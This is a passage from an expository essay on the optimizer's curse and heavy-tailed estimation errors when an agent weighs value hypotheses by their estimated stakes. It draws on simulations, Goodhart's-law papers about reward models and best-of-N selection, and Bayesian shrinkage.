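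An overestimate can change the agent's choice when some estimates are less reliable than others. In a second simulation, titotal divides the 100 threats into 50 "grounded" ones, with errors of one order of magnitude, and 50 "speculative" ones, with errors of two, and draws the true probabilities of both groups from the same distribution. In the median case, the top speculative threat appears 175 times as dangerous as the top grounded threat, but the grounded threat is actually 4 times as dangerous as the speculative one. titotal notes that the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the existential risk from AI at 100 times that from nuclear war. Someone who accepted those estimates but thought the AI estimate was much less reliable could reasonably rank nuclear war higher.

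An earlier simulation by titotal, which used charities instead of threats, shows how much worse such a mistake can make the outcome. The true effects of all 30 charities came from the same distribution, but the estimates for half of them had errors four times as large as the others'. The charity with the highest estimate came from this less reliable half 93% of the time. Ignoring that half saved nearly twice as many lives on average.

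One commenter on the existential-risk post, dan.pandori, argued that the choice of parameters fully explains the result, because the true probabilities in the simulation differ by a factor of only about 100 while the errors span eight orders of magnitude. In reply, titotal reran the simulation with more widely spread threats and smaller errors, and still got a median overestimate by a factor of more than 100. That is several hundred times smaller than the headline figure, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the inputs, even if its direction doesn't.

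Another commenter, Jack_S, pointed out that the model nearly rules out high-probability threats by assumption and has no process for updating on evidence. He also disputed titotal's suggestion that concern about AI spread from an early overestimate within a small community, since many people identified the risk independently. He argued that an uncertain threat with a high estimate can be the best one to research, because it is valuable to learn whether the estimate is right. That is a reason to investigate a hypothesis with high estimated stakes, but not to act as if the estimate were correct.

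Jim Buhler questioned whether any common prior exists for causes as different as global health and extinction risk. Someone who has seen many global health programs knows roughly how effective they tend to be and can discount an implausibly high estimate for one. It is less clear what value an estimate of extinction risk should move towards. Value hypotheses raise the same problem, perhaps more severely, because what counts as large stakes may differ between them.

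titotal describes the post as "not a rigorous scientific article". Nobody can check the true probabilities of extinction, and titotal thinks that if the argument is wrong, the power law is the most likely reason. The model also leaves out correlations between threats, which would probably make the overestimate smaller. The evidence for the power law is the sizes of earthquakes, wars, floods and similar events, and there is no comparable record of the true stakes of moral theories. The reversal between grounded and speculative threats applies more readily to value hypotheses than the factor of 50,000 does, because the reversal depends mainly on the difference in reliability.

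### Linear and diminishing returns

In the same discussion, a commenter called David T argued that the optimizer's curse alone is a reason to spread resources over several causes. Another, simon, replied that this doesn't follow. An agent that maximizes expected value puts everything into the best option, even after correcting its estimates, unless returns diminish. So the effect of an overestimate of stakes on how the agent divides a budget depends on how returns change as spending increases.

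Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, illustrates the linear case with a robot that can move one square left or right each turn, or stay where it is. Two squares matter, with an empty one between them. Under one hypothesis, each turn the robot spends on the left-hand square is worth 1, and under the other, each turn on the right-hand square is worth 1. The robot gives the left-hand hypothesis a credence of 50.1% and the right-hand one 49.9%, and it will never learn which is correct. To maximize the credence-weighted sum of the two, it should go to the left-hand square and stay there forever.

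If the robot overestimated the stakes of the right-hand hypothesis by 0.5%, it would instead go right and stay there forever. Its behavior would change about as much as it could, but the true expected value per turn would fall only from 0.501 to 0.499.

Armstrong then adds diminishing returns. After the robot has spent n turns on a square, the next turn there is worth 1/(log n + 1). He finds that if the robot also discounts the future, its best policy is to visit both squares infinitely often, as long as its credence in each hypothesis is above zero. But these returns diminish very slowly. If one hypothesis had 19 times the weight of the other, the robot would spend about 66 million turns on the favored square before a first turn on the other became equally valuable, ignoring travel time.

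The division of a budget shows the effect of different curves more directly. Suppose two hypotheses have equal true weights, but the agent overestimates the stakes of one of them tenfold. It gives that hypothesis a share x of the budget and the other 1 − x. With square-root returns, it maximizes

10√x + √(1 − x).

At the best split, moving a little money either way gains nothing, so 10/√x = 1/√(1 − x). Squaring both sides gives x/(1 − x) = 100, so x is 100/101, or about 99%. With logarithmic returns the condition is 10/x = 1/(1 − x), so x is 10/11, or about 91%. With linear returns the agent gives everything to the overestimated hypothesis.

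We can measure the damage by how much money would do the same good if the agent divided it evenly, as the true weights recommend.

| Returns | Share for the overestimated hypothesis | Budget that would do as much good if split evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 100% | 100% |
| Square root | 99% | 60% |
| Logarithmic | 91% | 57% |

When two hypotheses deserve equal weight and returns are linear, every split of the budget is equally good, so an overestimate does no harm even if it produces the most lopsided split. If returns diminish, the agent divides the budget between both hypotheses, but the overestimate leaves one with so little that about 40% of the budget is wasted.

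Linear returns are more dangerous when the true weights differ. Suppose the overestimated hypothesis has a fifth of the other's true weight. A tenfold overestimate makes it appear to have twice the other's weight. Under linear returns, the agent then gives it the whole budget and loses 80% of the achievable value. Under square-root returns, the agent gives it 80% of the budget and loses about 39% of the achievable value.

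More generally, if returns grow as x^r, with r between 0 and 1, the ratio of the two shares is the ratio of the estimated weights raised to the power 1/(1 − r). With square-root returns, the tenfold error in the weights becomes a hundredfold error in the ratio of the shares, and the error is larger still when returns are closer to linear. With logarithmic returns, the error stays tenfold. The error shrinks only if returns flatten out faster than a logarithm, as they do when, under some hypothesis, a modest amount is nearly enough.

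Actions that serve both hypotheses can also limit the effect of an overestimate. Armstrong adds two squares to the robot's world. One is worth 0.7 per turn on the left-hand hypothesis and 0.5 on the right-hand one, and the other has these values reversed. The best action is now to stay on the first, which is worth about 0.6 per turn under the mixture, compared with 0.501 for the left-hand square. The robot would have to overestimate the left-hand stakes by about 1.7 times before it preferred the left-hand square. There may be no such compromise when hypotheses are directly opposed, as in Armstrong's example of keeping people happy versus negative utilitarianism, which gives priority to reducing suffering. Small errors can then push the agent from one extreme to the other.

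Armstrong nonetheless argues that committing fully to the leading hypothesis can be optimal given the agent's beliefs. Suppose someone cares only about the right-hand square and must choose the robot's policy before learning which hypothesis will get the higher credence. If the robot commits to the leading hypothesis, she has an even chance of getting every turn. If it moves back and forth, she gets less than half of the turns, because the robot spends some on the empty square in between. With linear returns, an even chance of every turn is worth as much as a guaranteed half of them, so she should prefer the robot to commit. She would object only after learning that her hypothesis had the lower credence.

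This argument assumes that her hypothesis is as likely to lead as its rival. That holds in the robot's world, where both hypotheses have the same stakes by construction and the robot knows them exactly. When estimated stakes help decide which hypothesis leads, it holds only if the errors in those estimates don't favor some hypotheses over others. In titotal's charity simulation the errors did favor some options, and the reliable half of the options won only 7% of the time. With errors like these, an advocate of a hypothesis with modest, well-understood stakes would have no reason to accept the policy in advance.

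Armstrong sees a related problem with hypotheses that are easy to satisfy, which attract the agent's effort much as overvalued leases attract winning bids. He proposes rescaling all the hypotheses to a common range, which introduces some small distortions. If an agent rescaled stakes this way, no hypothesis could win because its stakes were overestimated, but the agent would also have to treat a trivial matter under one hypothesis as equal to a grave one under another.

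## What changes when errors in stakes are heavy-tailed?

How much an agent overestimates the winning hypothesis's stakes depends on how often its estimates contain extreme errors. If the errors are normally distributed, errors of more than four standard deviations are about 110 times as common as errors of more than five. If they are *heavy-tailed*, extreme errors are much more common, and the winning estimate may be enormous almost entirely because of error.

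Let F̄(x) be the probability that an error exceeds x. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) calls a distribution heavy-tailed if, for every positive c, e^(cx) × F̄(x) grows without limit as x increases. This means the tail falls more slowly than any exponential. The simplest example is a *power law*, F̄(x) = x^(−α) for x above 1, where α is the *tail index* and a smaller index means a heavier tail. With α = 2, an error above 4 has a 64% chance of being above 5. Lognormal distributions are also heavy-tailed, while normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

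### Why might errors in stakes have heavy tails?

A stakes estimate is often the product of four uncertain factors, so the logarithm of its error is the sum of the logarithms of the factors' errors. By the central limit theorem, a sum of many independent errors is approximately normal. The error in the estimate is therefore roughly lognormal if no single factor dominates.

Suppose each of the four factors is typically off by a factor of ten in either direction, so that the error in its base-10 logarithm has a standard deviation of 1. If the errors are independent, their sum has a standard deviation of √4 = 2, and the product is typically off by a factor of 100. titotal assumed this spread for estimates of existential risk. About 2% of such estimates are at least 10,000 times too high.

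Uncertainty about how long something will grow can produce a power law. Suppose a population grows at rate g, and an agent overestimates how long the growth will last by a time T, which follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/λ. The agent then overestimates the final population by a factor of e^(gT), and the probability that this factor exceeds x is

P(T > ln x / g) = x^(−λ/g).

This is a power law with tail index λ/g. With growth of 2% a year, the index is 2 if the average overestimate is 25 years and 0.5 if it is 100 years.

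Dividing by an uncertain number can have the same effect. To convert between two theories, an agent may divide by the weight that one of them gives to welfare. If its estimate of that weight is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the result exceeds x whenever the estimate is below 1/x. This happens with probability 1/x, which is a power law with α = 1.

Feedback may also cause heavy-tailed errors. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) suggest that when an algorithm changes the environment that produces its future data, this feedback may create heavy-tailed gaps between its tested and actual performance. They call this part of their discussion speculative.

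### How fast does the largest error grow?

The largest of n independent errors is usually near the level that a single error exceeds with probability 1/n. For a power law with tail x^(−α), that level is n^(1/α). For a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the tail falls roughly as exp(−x²/2σ²), so the level is about σ√(2 ln n).

| Distribution of errors | Approximate largest error | n = 100 | n = 10,000 |
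|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, σ = 1 | √(2 ln n) | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| Lognormal, logarithm has σ = 1 | exp(√(2 ln n)) | 21 | 73 |
| Power law, α = 3 | n^(1/3) | 4.6 | 22 |
| Power law, α = 2 | n^(1/2) | 10 | 100 |
| Power law, α = 1 | n | 100 | 10,000 |
| Power law, α = 0.5 | n² | 10,000 | 100 million |

The normal and lognormal formulas are somewhat too high when n is small. For example, the largest of 100 normal errors averages 2.5. But the growth rates still differ clearly: when an agent considers 10,000 hypotheses instead of 100, its largest normal error rises by about 40%, while its largest power-law error with α = 2 rises tenfold.

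A power law eventually outgrows any lognormal, but by these formulas, the power law with α = 3 overtakes the lognormal in the table only when n reaches about 66 million. For any list of hypotheses that an agent could plausibly write down, the lognormal errors are worse.

Heavy tails also widen the gap between the largest error and the second largest. When errors follow a power law, the ratio of these two follows the same power law, however many errors there are. With α = 1, the largest error has a 50% chance of being at least twice the second largest. If an agent's errors were like this, one hypothesis would often seem to matter far more than all the others, even if the true stakes were equal.

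### What if the mean is infinite?

A power law with minimum 1 and tail exponent α has mean α/(α − 1) when α is greater than 1, and an infinite mean otherwise. The mean is 2 when α = 2 and 11 when α = 1.1. If a multiplicative error has an infinite mean, rescaling can't bring the mean down to 1, so the estimates can't be unbiased and Smith and Winkler's theorem doesn't apply.

Each estimate is still a finite number, so the agent can compute the mixture, but a single error may dominate it. With α = 0.5 and many hypotheses of equal true weight, the other estimates add up, on average, to only about as much as the largest one. Averaging repeated estimates of the same stakes makes the typical error larger. The sum of 100 such errors is typically around 10,000, so their average is around 100, far above a typical single error.

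The agent might instead account for its uncertainty by using the expected stakes under each hypothesis. If its beliefs about the stakes have a tail index of 1 or less, that expectation is infinite. In the running example, if the rare hypothesis has infinite expected stakes, action B has infinite expected value whether the agent's credence in that hypothesis is 0.05 or one in a billion. If the common hypothesis also has infinite expected stakes, both actions have infinite expected value and the mixture can't rank them.

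The agent could avoid this by assuming that stakes have some maximum. With α = 0.5, there is a 50% chance that the stakes are below 4. If the agent counts anything above a million as a million, the expected stakes are about 2,000. If it sets the maximum at a trillion, they are about 2 million. The agent's choice may then depend almost entirely on the maximum it assumes, which lies in the part of the distribution it knows least about.

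### What can an agent infer from an extreme estimate?

Kwa and his co-authors study reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a language model to produce answers that score highly on a learned *reward model*. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, hoping to limit the damage from errors in the scores. Kwa and his co-authors prove that if the errors are heavy-tailed, a model can obtain arbitrarily high scores with almost no penalty while being no more useful than the original.

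Two of their theorems leave out training and cover a simpler setting, where a score U is the sum of a true value V and an error X. They describe what happens to the average true value among cases where U is at least t, as t increases.

Theorem 5 concerns heavy-tailed error. It assumes that V and X are independent and makes three further assumptions:

- V has a finite mean.
- X is *subexponential*, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. For large x, the sum of two independent draws is about twice as likely as a single draw to exceed x, because a large sum nearly always comes from one large draw. Lognormal and power-law errors qualify.
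- The tail of V is lighter than that of X by more than a linear factor, so that t^p × F̄_V(t)/F̄_X(t) goes to zero for some p above 1.

The average of V among the selected cases then approaches its average across all cases, so in the limit, selecting for a high score does not raise the average of V. Kwa and his co-authors call this outcome *catastrophic Goodhart*.

The proof divides the possible values of V into four ranges. When V is moderate, X must be close to t, where the tail of X's distribution is so flat that all moderate values of V fit the score about equally well. V therefore keeps its original distribution. The other three ranges are too improbable to affect the average much.

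The third assumption is stricter than it may look. Suppose V has tail index 3 and X has tail index 2. Given a score above 100, the chance that V produced it is about 1%, but in that case V averages 150, which adds about 1.5 to V's expected value. At a threshold of 1,000, the chance is 0.1% and the average is 1,500, so the addition is still about 1.5, and it stays there as the threshold rises further. If V has tail index 4 instead, the addition is about 0.013 at a threshold of 100 and goes to zero as the threshold rises.

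Theorem 6 concerns errors with very light tails, meaning that F̄_X(t+1)/F̄_X(t) goes to zero as t grows. V and X are again independent, and V has a finite mean but no upper limit. The average of V among the selected cases then grows without limit as selection gets stricter. Normal errors meet the tail condition. Exponential errors don't, because their ratio is constant. They aren't heavy-tailed either, so neither theorem covers them.

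Kwa and Thomas had explained the intuition in an earlier blog post, *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (2023). A high total is much more likely to come from two fairly large parts than from one huge part when both parts of a score are normal, but the reverse holds when both are heavy-tailed. Suppose two parts add up to 10. If both are standard normal, an even split of 5 and 5 is about 70 billion times as likely as 10 and 0. If both have a density proportional to (1 + x)^(−3), a power law with α = 2, then 10 and 0 is 35 times as likely as 5 and 5. With heavy tails, one part therefore makes up almost all of a high score, and it is usually the part with the heavier tail.

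The post also points out that if error and true value are independent, selecting for a high score can't give a worse result on average than choosing at random. This is less reassuring for an agent weighing value hypotheses, because the agent could still do much worse than if it had ignored its stakes estimates and relied on credence alone. For example, an enormous error could lead it to act on a hypothesis with credence 0.001 and ordinary stakes, overriding hypotheses with similar stakes and hundreds of times the credence.

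### Heavy-tailed stakes are a different matter

A huge estimate is uninformative only if huge errors are more common than huge stakes. If the true stakes have the heavier tail, a huge estimate is more likely to reflect huge stakes than a huge error. For example, if the true stakes have tail index 2 and an independent, additive error has tail index 3, the stakes exceed 100 with probability one in 10,000 and the error with probability one in a million. An estimate above 100 is then about 99% likely to reflect large stakes.

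El-Mhamdi and Hoang study a measure that equals a goal plus an independent error, where both follow power laws with finite variance. They prove that if the goal has the heavier tail, the correlation between measure and goal among the options that score highest on the measure approaches 1 as selection becomes stricter. If the error has the heavier tail, the correlation becomes negative before returning to zero.

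El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a simple explanation of how score and true value can be negatively correlated even when the error is independent of the true value. When errors follow a power law, those above a threshold exceed it on average by an amount proportional to the threshold. Suppose the error has tail index 3 and an option has scored at least 10. If its true value is 1, the error must be at least 9, and the expected score is 14.5. If its true value is 0, the error must be at least 10, and the expected score is 15. Among the options that pass the threshold, the worse ones therefore tend to score higher.

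As selection gets stricter, the outcome eventually depends on whether the goal or the error has the heavier tail, even if the difference is slight, but selection may have to be extremely strict before this happens. In one example, the error had the heavier tail, but its standard deviation was 1/256 that of the goal. Stricter selection began to do harm only at around the top one in four million options.

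An agent sees only the sum of the true stakes and its error. A few enormous estimates could mean that some hypotheses really have enormous stakes, or that the agent's errors are heavy-tailed. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* considers the same problem for people who rate plans for AI alignment. Since nobody knows whether the true quality of such plans is heavy-tailed, Kwa and Thomas recommend making sure that the errors in the ratings are not.

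### Three regimes for the best of N answers

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) studies a common way of improving a language model's answers, in which the model writes N answers to a question, a reward model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. As N increases, the choice depends increasingly on the very top of the score range. With 64 answers, the winner comes from the top 1% of scores about half the time. A reward model that is accurate on average can therefore still select bad answers if its highest scores are unreliable.

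In this model, an answer's true value lies between a minimum and a maximum, and its score is that value plus an independent error. An extremely high score must contain a large error, but the error needed is slightly smaller if the true value is higher. The score is therefore evidence of a higher true value only to the extent that the smaller error is more probable.

An answer with a high true value needs a smaller error to reach a given high score, so it is more likely to get that score than an answer with a low true value. With normal errors, this advantage grows with the score, and the expected true value approaches the highest possible value. With *Laplace* errors, which have an exponential tail on each side, the advantage is constant, so the expected true value levels off above the average but below the maximum. With heavy-tailed errors, the advantage disappears as the score grows, because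 an error of 1,000 is hardly less likely than one of 999. The expected true value then returns to the average across all answers.

Suppose that, before scoring, an answer is equally likely to be wrong, with a true value of 0, or right, with a true value of 1. The following table gives the chance that it is right when the normal error has a standard deviation of 1 and the other two distributions have a scale of 1. Student's t is a bell-shaped distribution with power-law tails.

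| Score | Normal error | Laplace error | Student's t error, tail index 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 68% |
| 50 | almost 100% | 73% | 52% |

In the heavy-tailed case, a score of 2 is better evidence of a right answer than a score of 50, so there is a best number of answers to choose from. Gui and colleagues calculate that this number is 11 for the error in the last column. With a tail index of 5, it is between 22 and 24.

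They also show that the errors need not be heavy-tailed most of the time. If a heavy-tailed error occasionally replaces a normal one, however rarely, sufficiently extreme scores come almost entirely from the replacements. Suppose an agent estimates stakes carefully but uses the wrong unit once in a thousand estimates. If it compares ten hypotheses, the chance of any such mistake is at most 1%. If it compares 10,000, it will probably make about ten, and the highest estimate will very likely contain one of them.

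El-Mhamdi and Hoang tried lognormal errors with a bounded goal but could not solve the case mathematically. In their numerical calculations, as selection became stricter, the average true value rose, fell, and then rose to a new high. They warned that the calculations might be unreliable. Lognormal errors belong to Gui and colleagues' heavy-tailed regime, so the second rise, if real, must eventually reverse, though perhaps only at scores too rare to occur in practice.

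### What if the error depends on the true value?

All these results assume that errors are independent of the truth. Gui and colleagues find that without this assumption, even normally distributed errors can be harmful. If the standard deviation of the error depends on the true value, extreme scores tend to come from options with whichever true value has the noisiest scores. If that value is low, choosing the option with the highest score can be worse than choosing at random.

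Suppose a hypothesis is equally likely to be serious, with true stakes of 10 and an estimation error with a standard deviation of 1, or trivial, with true stakes of 0 and an error with a standard deviation of 2. An estimate of 15 is five standard deviations from the truth if the hypothesis is serious and 7.5 if it is trivial, so the hypothesis is probably serious. An estimate of 30 is 20 standard deviations from the truth if the hypothesis is serious and 15 if it is trivial, so the hypothesis is almost certainly trivial. The more likely answer changes from serious to trivial at an estimate of about 20.

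In the previous section's example of a reliable and an unreliable procedure, a very high estimate gave the agent reason to largely ignore it. Here such an estimate is evidence that the stakes are low. This could happen in practice if the hypotheses whose stakes are hardest to estimate are also the ones with low stakes.

Kwa and his co-authors give a related example in which the true value follows a standard normal distribution. Scores contain normal errors of standard deviation 2 when the true value is between −1 and 1, and are exact otherwise. A very high score is then far more likely to come from a middling value with a large error than from an extreme value, so the average true value of the selected cases stays finite. It would grow without limit if every score had independent errors of the same size, so removing the errors from only the most extreme values makes selection worse. The paper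 gives the limit of the average as 0, but it should be 1, because with normal errors very high scores come mostly from values near the top of the range that contains errors.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, work out two cases of dependence in detail. In one, goal and error are jointly normal with mean zero. If a is the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance, the average goal among options with a measure above m is approximately

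m × (a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

for large m. With a = 4 and b = 1, the fraction is 0.8 when goal and error are independent. It falls to 0.71 when c = 1, because the error then accounts for more of a high score, and rises to 1 when c = −1.

They assume that the goal varies more than the error, so the fraction is positive and the goal keeps rising with the measure, but the correlation between the two among the selected options goes to zero. They call this *benign* Goodhart because selection still works, even though the measure becomes a poor guide to differences among the top options. If the error varies more than the goal, the fraction can be negative, and selecting for a high measure then selects for a low goal. For example, the fraction is −0.25 when a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5.

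In their other case, the goal is exponentially distributed with mean 1. The error follows a power law overall, but it tends to be larger when the goal is smaller. As selection becomes stricter, the average goal falls towards zero, its lowest possible value. Surprisingly, it falls faster when the error has a lighter tail. If the smallest possible error is 1 and the threshold is 100, the average goal is about one ten-thousandth with a tail index of 2 and about one millionth with a tail index of 3. Majka and El-Mhamdi explain that a lighter tail makes any given large error a stronger sign that the goal is small.

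El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an even worse case, in which the goal has no lower limit and the error has heavier tails when the goal's value is lower. The error averages zero and has the same variance at every value of the goal, yet strict selection makes the goal's average value infinitely bad. Stakes can't be negative, so the worst outcome when selecting a value hypothesis is that its true stakes are near zero, as in Majka and El-Mhamdi's example.

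### Do real scores have heavy-tailed errors?

Gui and colleagues tested their theory in 162 simulated settings that combined three distributions of true value, six degrees of correlation between score and truth, and nine kinds of error, with up to 512 answers to choose from. In 54 primary settings, the true values were uniformly distributed, which the theory allows. As the number of answers grew, the average true value of the chosen answer eventually fell in 24 of these settings and kept rising in 20. In the other 10, it levelled off or the result was unclear.

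The 24 downturns occurred in all the settings with Student's t errors and a tail index of 2.5, 3, 4 or 6, and in no others. With an index of 30, the average kept rising up to 512 answers, even though it must eventually return to its starting point. Errors can therefore meet the definition of heavy-tailed without causing harm at any realistic number of options.

In 12 more simulations, errors were normally distributed, but their size depended on the true value. When better answers had noisier scores, choosing from more answers always helped. When worse answers had noisier scores, results clearly declined in four of the six settings as the number of answers grew, and in the worst setting they fell below those of random selection.

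Failures were much rarer with real reward models. The researchers had a language model write 256 answers to each of 500 problems from MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and did the same for a set of easier ones. Four reward models scored the answers. When the researchers gave them both the question and the answer, choosing from more answers never clearly reduced the share of correct choices. When they gave them only the answers, one model, Tulu, failed clearly on MATH-500. Its share of correct choices peaked with 4 answers to choose from and was 5.97 percentage points lower with 256. The missing question may not be the cause, because the failure disappeared when the researchers hid the question but kept the usual chat format.

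They also examined 13 reward models on five public sets of tasks, 65 combinations in all. In six, all of which involved writing code, the top-scoring eighth of answers was worse than average. Quality clearly rose and then declined in only one of the six as the number of answers to choose from grew. Three others did worse than random selection as soon as there was more than one answer. Each question had only 32 answers, so a decline that starts beyond that number would not have appeared.

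Kwa and his co-authors examined the tails directly in two smaller reward models. The scores of ordinary generated text appeared roughly normal, although one model's scores for random text were ambiguous. They take this as a sign that the errors are light-tailed too. Earlier research still found that quality fell under strong optimization, and they think this happened because the errors depend on true quality. If so, that dependence has caused more trouble in practice than heavy tails.

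### Do the results apply to stakes?

These papers are about scores for answers and other general measures, and none tested estimates of moral stakes. The finding that reward models rarely fail is weak evidence about an estimate that multiplies four uncertain factors. The theorems could apply to any estimate that meets their assumptions, but estimates of stakes may not meet them. Gui and colleagues assume that the range of true values is known, and an agent may have no idea how large stakes can be. Most of the results also require an additive error that is independent of the true value, whereas errors in stakes probably tend to be multiplicative.

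A multiplicative error grows with the true stakes, so the largest stakes have the noisiest estimates. By Gui and colleagues' reasoning, an extreme estimate is therefore evidence of large stakes. Taking logarithms makes this precise because the error becomes additive. If the error factor is independent of the true stakes, and the stakes have an upper and a lower limit, the three regimes apply to the logarithm of the stakes.

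On the log scale, lognormal errors become normal. So although these errors are heavy-tailed on the original scale, a larger estimate is always evidence of larger stakes, however extreme the estimate is. Power-law errors become exponential, so the inferred stakes plateau as the estimate grows. The heavy-tailed regime applies only if the logarithm of the error is itself heavy-tailed.

Suppose an agent thinks a hypothesis has stakes of 10 with probability 99.9% and stakes of 1,000 with probability 0.1%. If the error in its estimate follows a power law with tail index α, a sufficiently high estimate is (1,000/10)^α times as likely under the larger stakes. With α = 1, such an estimate raises the odds of the larger stakes from 1:999 to 100:999, a probability of about 9%. An even higher estimate can't raise that probability further.

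| Multiplicative error | Probability that the stakes are 1,000, given an extremely high estimate |
|---|---|
| Lognormal | approaches 100% |
| Power law, α = 2 | 91% |
| Power law, α = 1 | 9% |
| Logarithm follows Student's t | returns to 0.1% |

The case in the last row can arise merely because an agent is unsure how unreliable its estimates are. If the agent believes that its errors are lognormal but has to infer their spread from a few past errors, standard statistical methods give it a Student's t distribution for the logarithm of the next error. The error factor then has an infinite mean, and the agent can learn almost nothing about the stakes from an extreme estimate.

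## How does shrinkage correct stakes estimates, and by how much?

Smith and Winkler propose correcting the optimizer's curse by choosing by posterior means instead of raw estimates. Statisticians call the resulting movement toward a typical value *shrinkage*. How far an estimate should move depends on how widely true stakes vary compared with the errors in estimating them.

### The formula for normal distributions

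Suppose that before making any estimate, the agent believes a hypothesis's true stakes t follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation τ. Its estimate s equals t plus a normal error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. By Bayes' rule, the probability density of t given s is proportional to the prior density of t times the density of s given t:

exp(−(t − m)²/2τ²) × exp(−(s − t)²/2σ²).

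The combined exponent is quadratic in t, so the posterior is also normal and its mean is at its peak. At the peak the derivative of the exponent is zero, which gives

(t − m)/τ² = (s − t)/σ².

Solving for t gives the posterior mean:

m + B(s − m), where B = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

B is the fraction of the estimate's distance from the prior mean that the agent keeps. It is 0.8 if the typical error is half the typical variation in true stakes, 0.5 if the two are equal, and 0.1 if the error is three times the variation. The variance of estimates across hypotheses is τ² + σ², so B is also the share of that variance that comes from real differences in stakes. The posterior variance is Bσ², which is smaller than the error variance σ².

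The mixture is linear in the stakes. So if the agent knows its credences and how each hypothesis ranks the actions, it can replace each stakes estimate with its posterior mean, and each action's total will then equal its expected value given all the estimates.

### Why posterior means do not disappoint on average

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), a blog post about Smith and Winkler's paper, gives a short proof that choosing by posterior means removes the curse. To apply the proof to stakes, let S be the full set of stakes estimates and E[t_i | S] the posterior mean for hypothesis i. The agent picks the hypothesis k with the largest product of credence and posterior mean.

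1. Once the agent has S, it can work out which hypothesis is k, so the choice of k contains no information beyond S.
2. Given S, the true stakes of k average E[t_k | S], which is exactly the figure the agent used. The expected disappointment given S is therefore zero.
3. This is true for every possible S, so the average over all of them is also zero.

The proof doesn't need normal distributions. It works for any rule for choosing k, provided that the rule uses nothing except S.

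The post also argues that shrinkage improves the choices themselves. Suppose the raw estimates favor a different hypothesis, j. Given S, the expected true weight of each hypothesis is its credence times its posterior mean, and k has the highest. Following k instead of j therefore raises the expected true weight unless the two are tied.

A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objected that adjusted estimates are still estimates, so they should have the same problem. In a passage quoted by another commenter, Smith and Winkler explain that raw estimates are right on average for given true values, which the decision maker doesn't know, while posterior means are right on average for given estimates, which she does know when she chooses.

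As τ grows, B approaches 1 and the posterior means approach the raw estimates, which lead to disappointment. This seems to conflict with the guarantee that posterior means do not disappoint on average. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* answers that if true values really vary that widely, errors seldom change which option comes out on top, and the disappointment is negligible. If the agent has a wide prior but the true values lie close together, the guarantee fails.

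For example, suppose three hypotheses have equal credence, and both the true stakes and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. The correct B is then 0.5. On average, the highest estimate is 1.20 above the prior mean, and the true stakes for that hypothesis are 0.60 above it. An agent that wrongly thinks τ is 3 uses B = 0.9 and expects 1.08, so it overestimates the stakes by 0.48 on average, only a little less than the 0.60 with no shrinkage. An agent that thinks τ is 1/3 uses B = 0.1 and expects 0.12, so it underestimates them by 0.48 on average.

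### Does it matter how many hypotheses the agent considered?

With a fixed prior, the agent should keep the same fraction of the winning estimate however many hypotheses it has considered, even though the winner's overestimate grows with that number. The statistician Philip Dawid pointed out in 1994 that a quantity's posterior distribution is the same whether one chose the quantity in advance or picked it because its estimate was the highest.

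*A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s* (Senn, 2008) demonstrates this with simulated drug trials. Each run has ten compounds. Their true effects have a standard deviation of 1, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 2. Senn took one compound at random in each of 500 runs, and the compound with the highest estimate in each of another 500. For each set, he then fitted a line predicting the true effect from the estimate. The slope was 0.19 for the random compounds and 0.20 for the selected ones, and the formula gives B = 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2 for both.

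Senn explains that a fixed prior already describes the whole population the compounds come from, so the other nine estimates add no information about the tenth. An agent comparing thirty hypotheses should therefore keep the same fraction B as an agent comparing three. The agent comparing thirty will usually subtract more from its highest estimate, because the highest of thirty estimates tends to be further from the prior mean than the highest of three.

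*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) explains when this reasoning applies. If a company tests many different product changes and launches the ones that do well, the posterior needs no further adjustment for selection, but it does need one if the company tests the same change many times and estimates the effect from only the successful tests. An agent would also need to adjust if it estimated one hypothesis's stakes in twenty ways and remembered only the largest figures.

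### Learning the prior from the estimates

Ben-Haim states the posterior-mean rule in his lecture notes and then asks where the distributions come from. An agent that has several estimates and knows how large their errors tend to be can get part of the answer from the estimates. Their average indicates the typical stakes. Their variance should be about τ² + σ², so subtracting σ² gives an estimate of τ².

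Smith and Winkler use a *hierarchical* model, in which the agent is also uncertain about the typical value. According to *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer*, each estimate then moves toward a weighted average of the agent's initial guess at the typical value and the mean of all the estimates. If most estimates are higher than expected, the agent concludes that typical stakes are probably higher than it thought, and shrinks its estimates less.

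In a hierarchical model, the correction to one estimate also depends on the other estimates and on how similar the agent expects the true values to be. Senn splits a prior variance of 1 into a part shared by all the compounds and a part, γ², specific to each. In his example, the prior mean is 0, the error variance is 0.5, the highest estimate is 3 and the others average 1. With a fixed prior, the other estimates don't matter, and the posterior mean for the highest is 3/1.5 = 2. His formula for the hierarchical case gives the following posterior means.

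| Part of the variance specific to each compound (γ²) | 1 estimate in total | 5 estimates | 100 estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.27 | 1.01 |
| 0.25 | 2.00 | 1.78 | 1.67 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.75 | 2.00 | 2.08 | 2.19 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

If γ² is 0, all the compounds have the same true effect, so an estimate of 3 among a hundred that average about 1 is almost certainly an error. If γ² is 0.75, the compounds' true effects differ, and the average of 1 is mainly evidence that the whole class is better than the prior suggested. After shrinkage, the highest estimate is still above 2. Senn finds this dependence on the prior disturbing, because γ² doesn't affect an inference about one compound but may be crucial when there are two or more. An agent with several value hypotheses likewise has to judge how similar their stakes are to one another, as well as how widely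 stakes vary overall.

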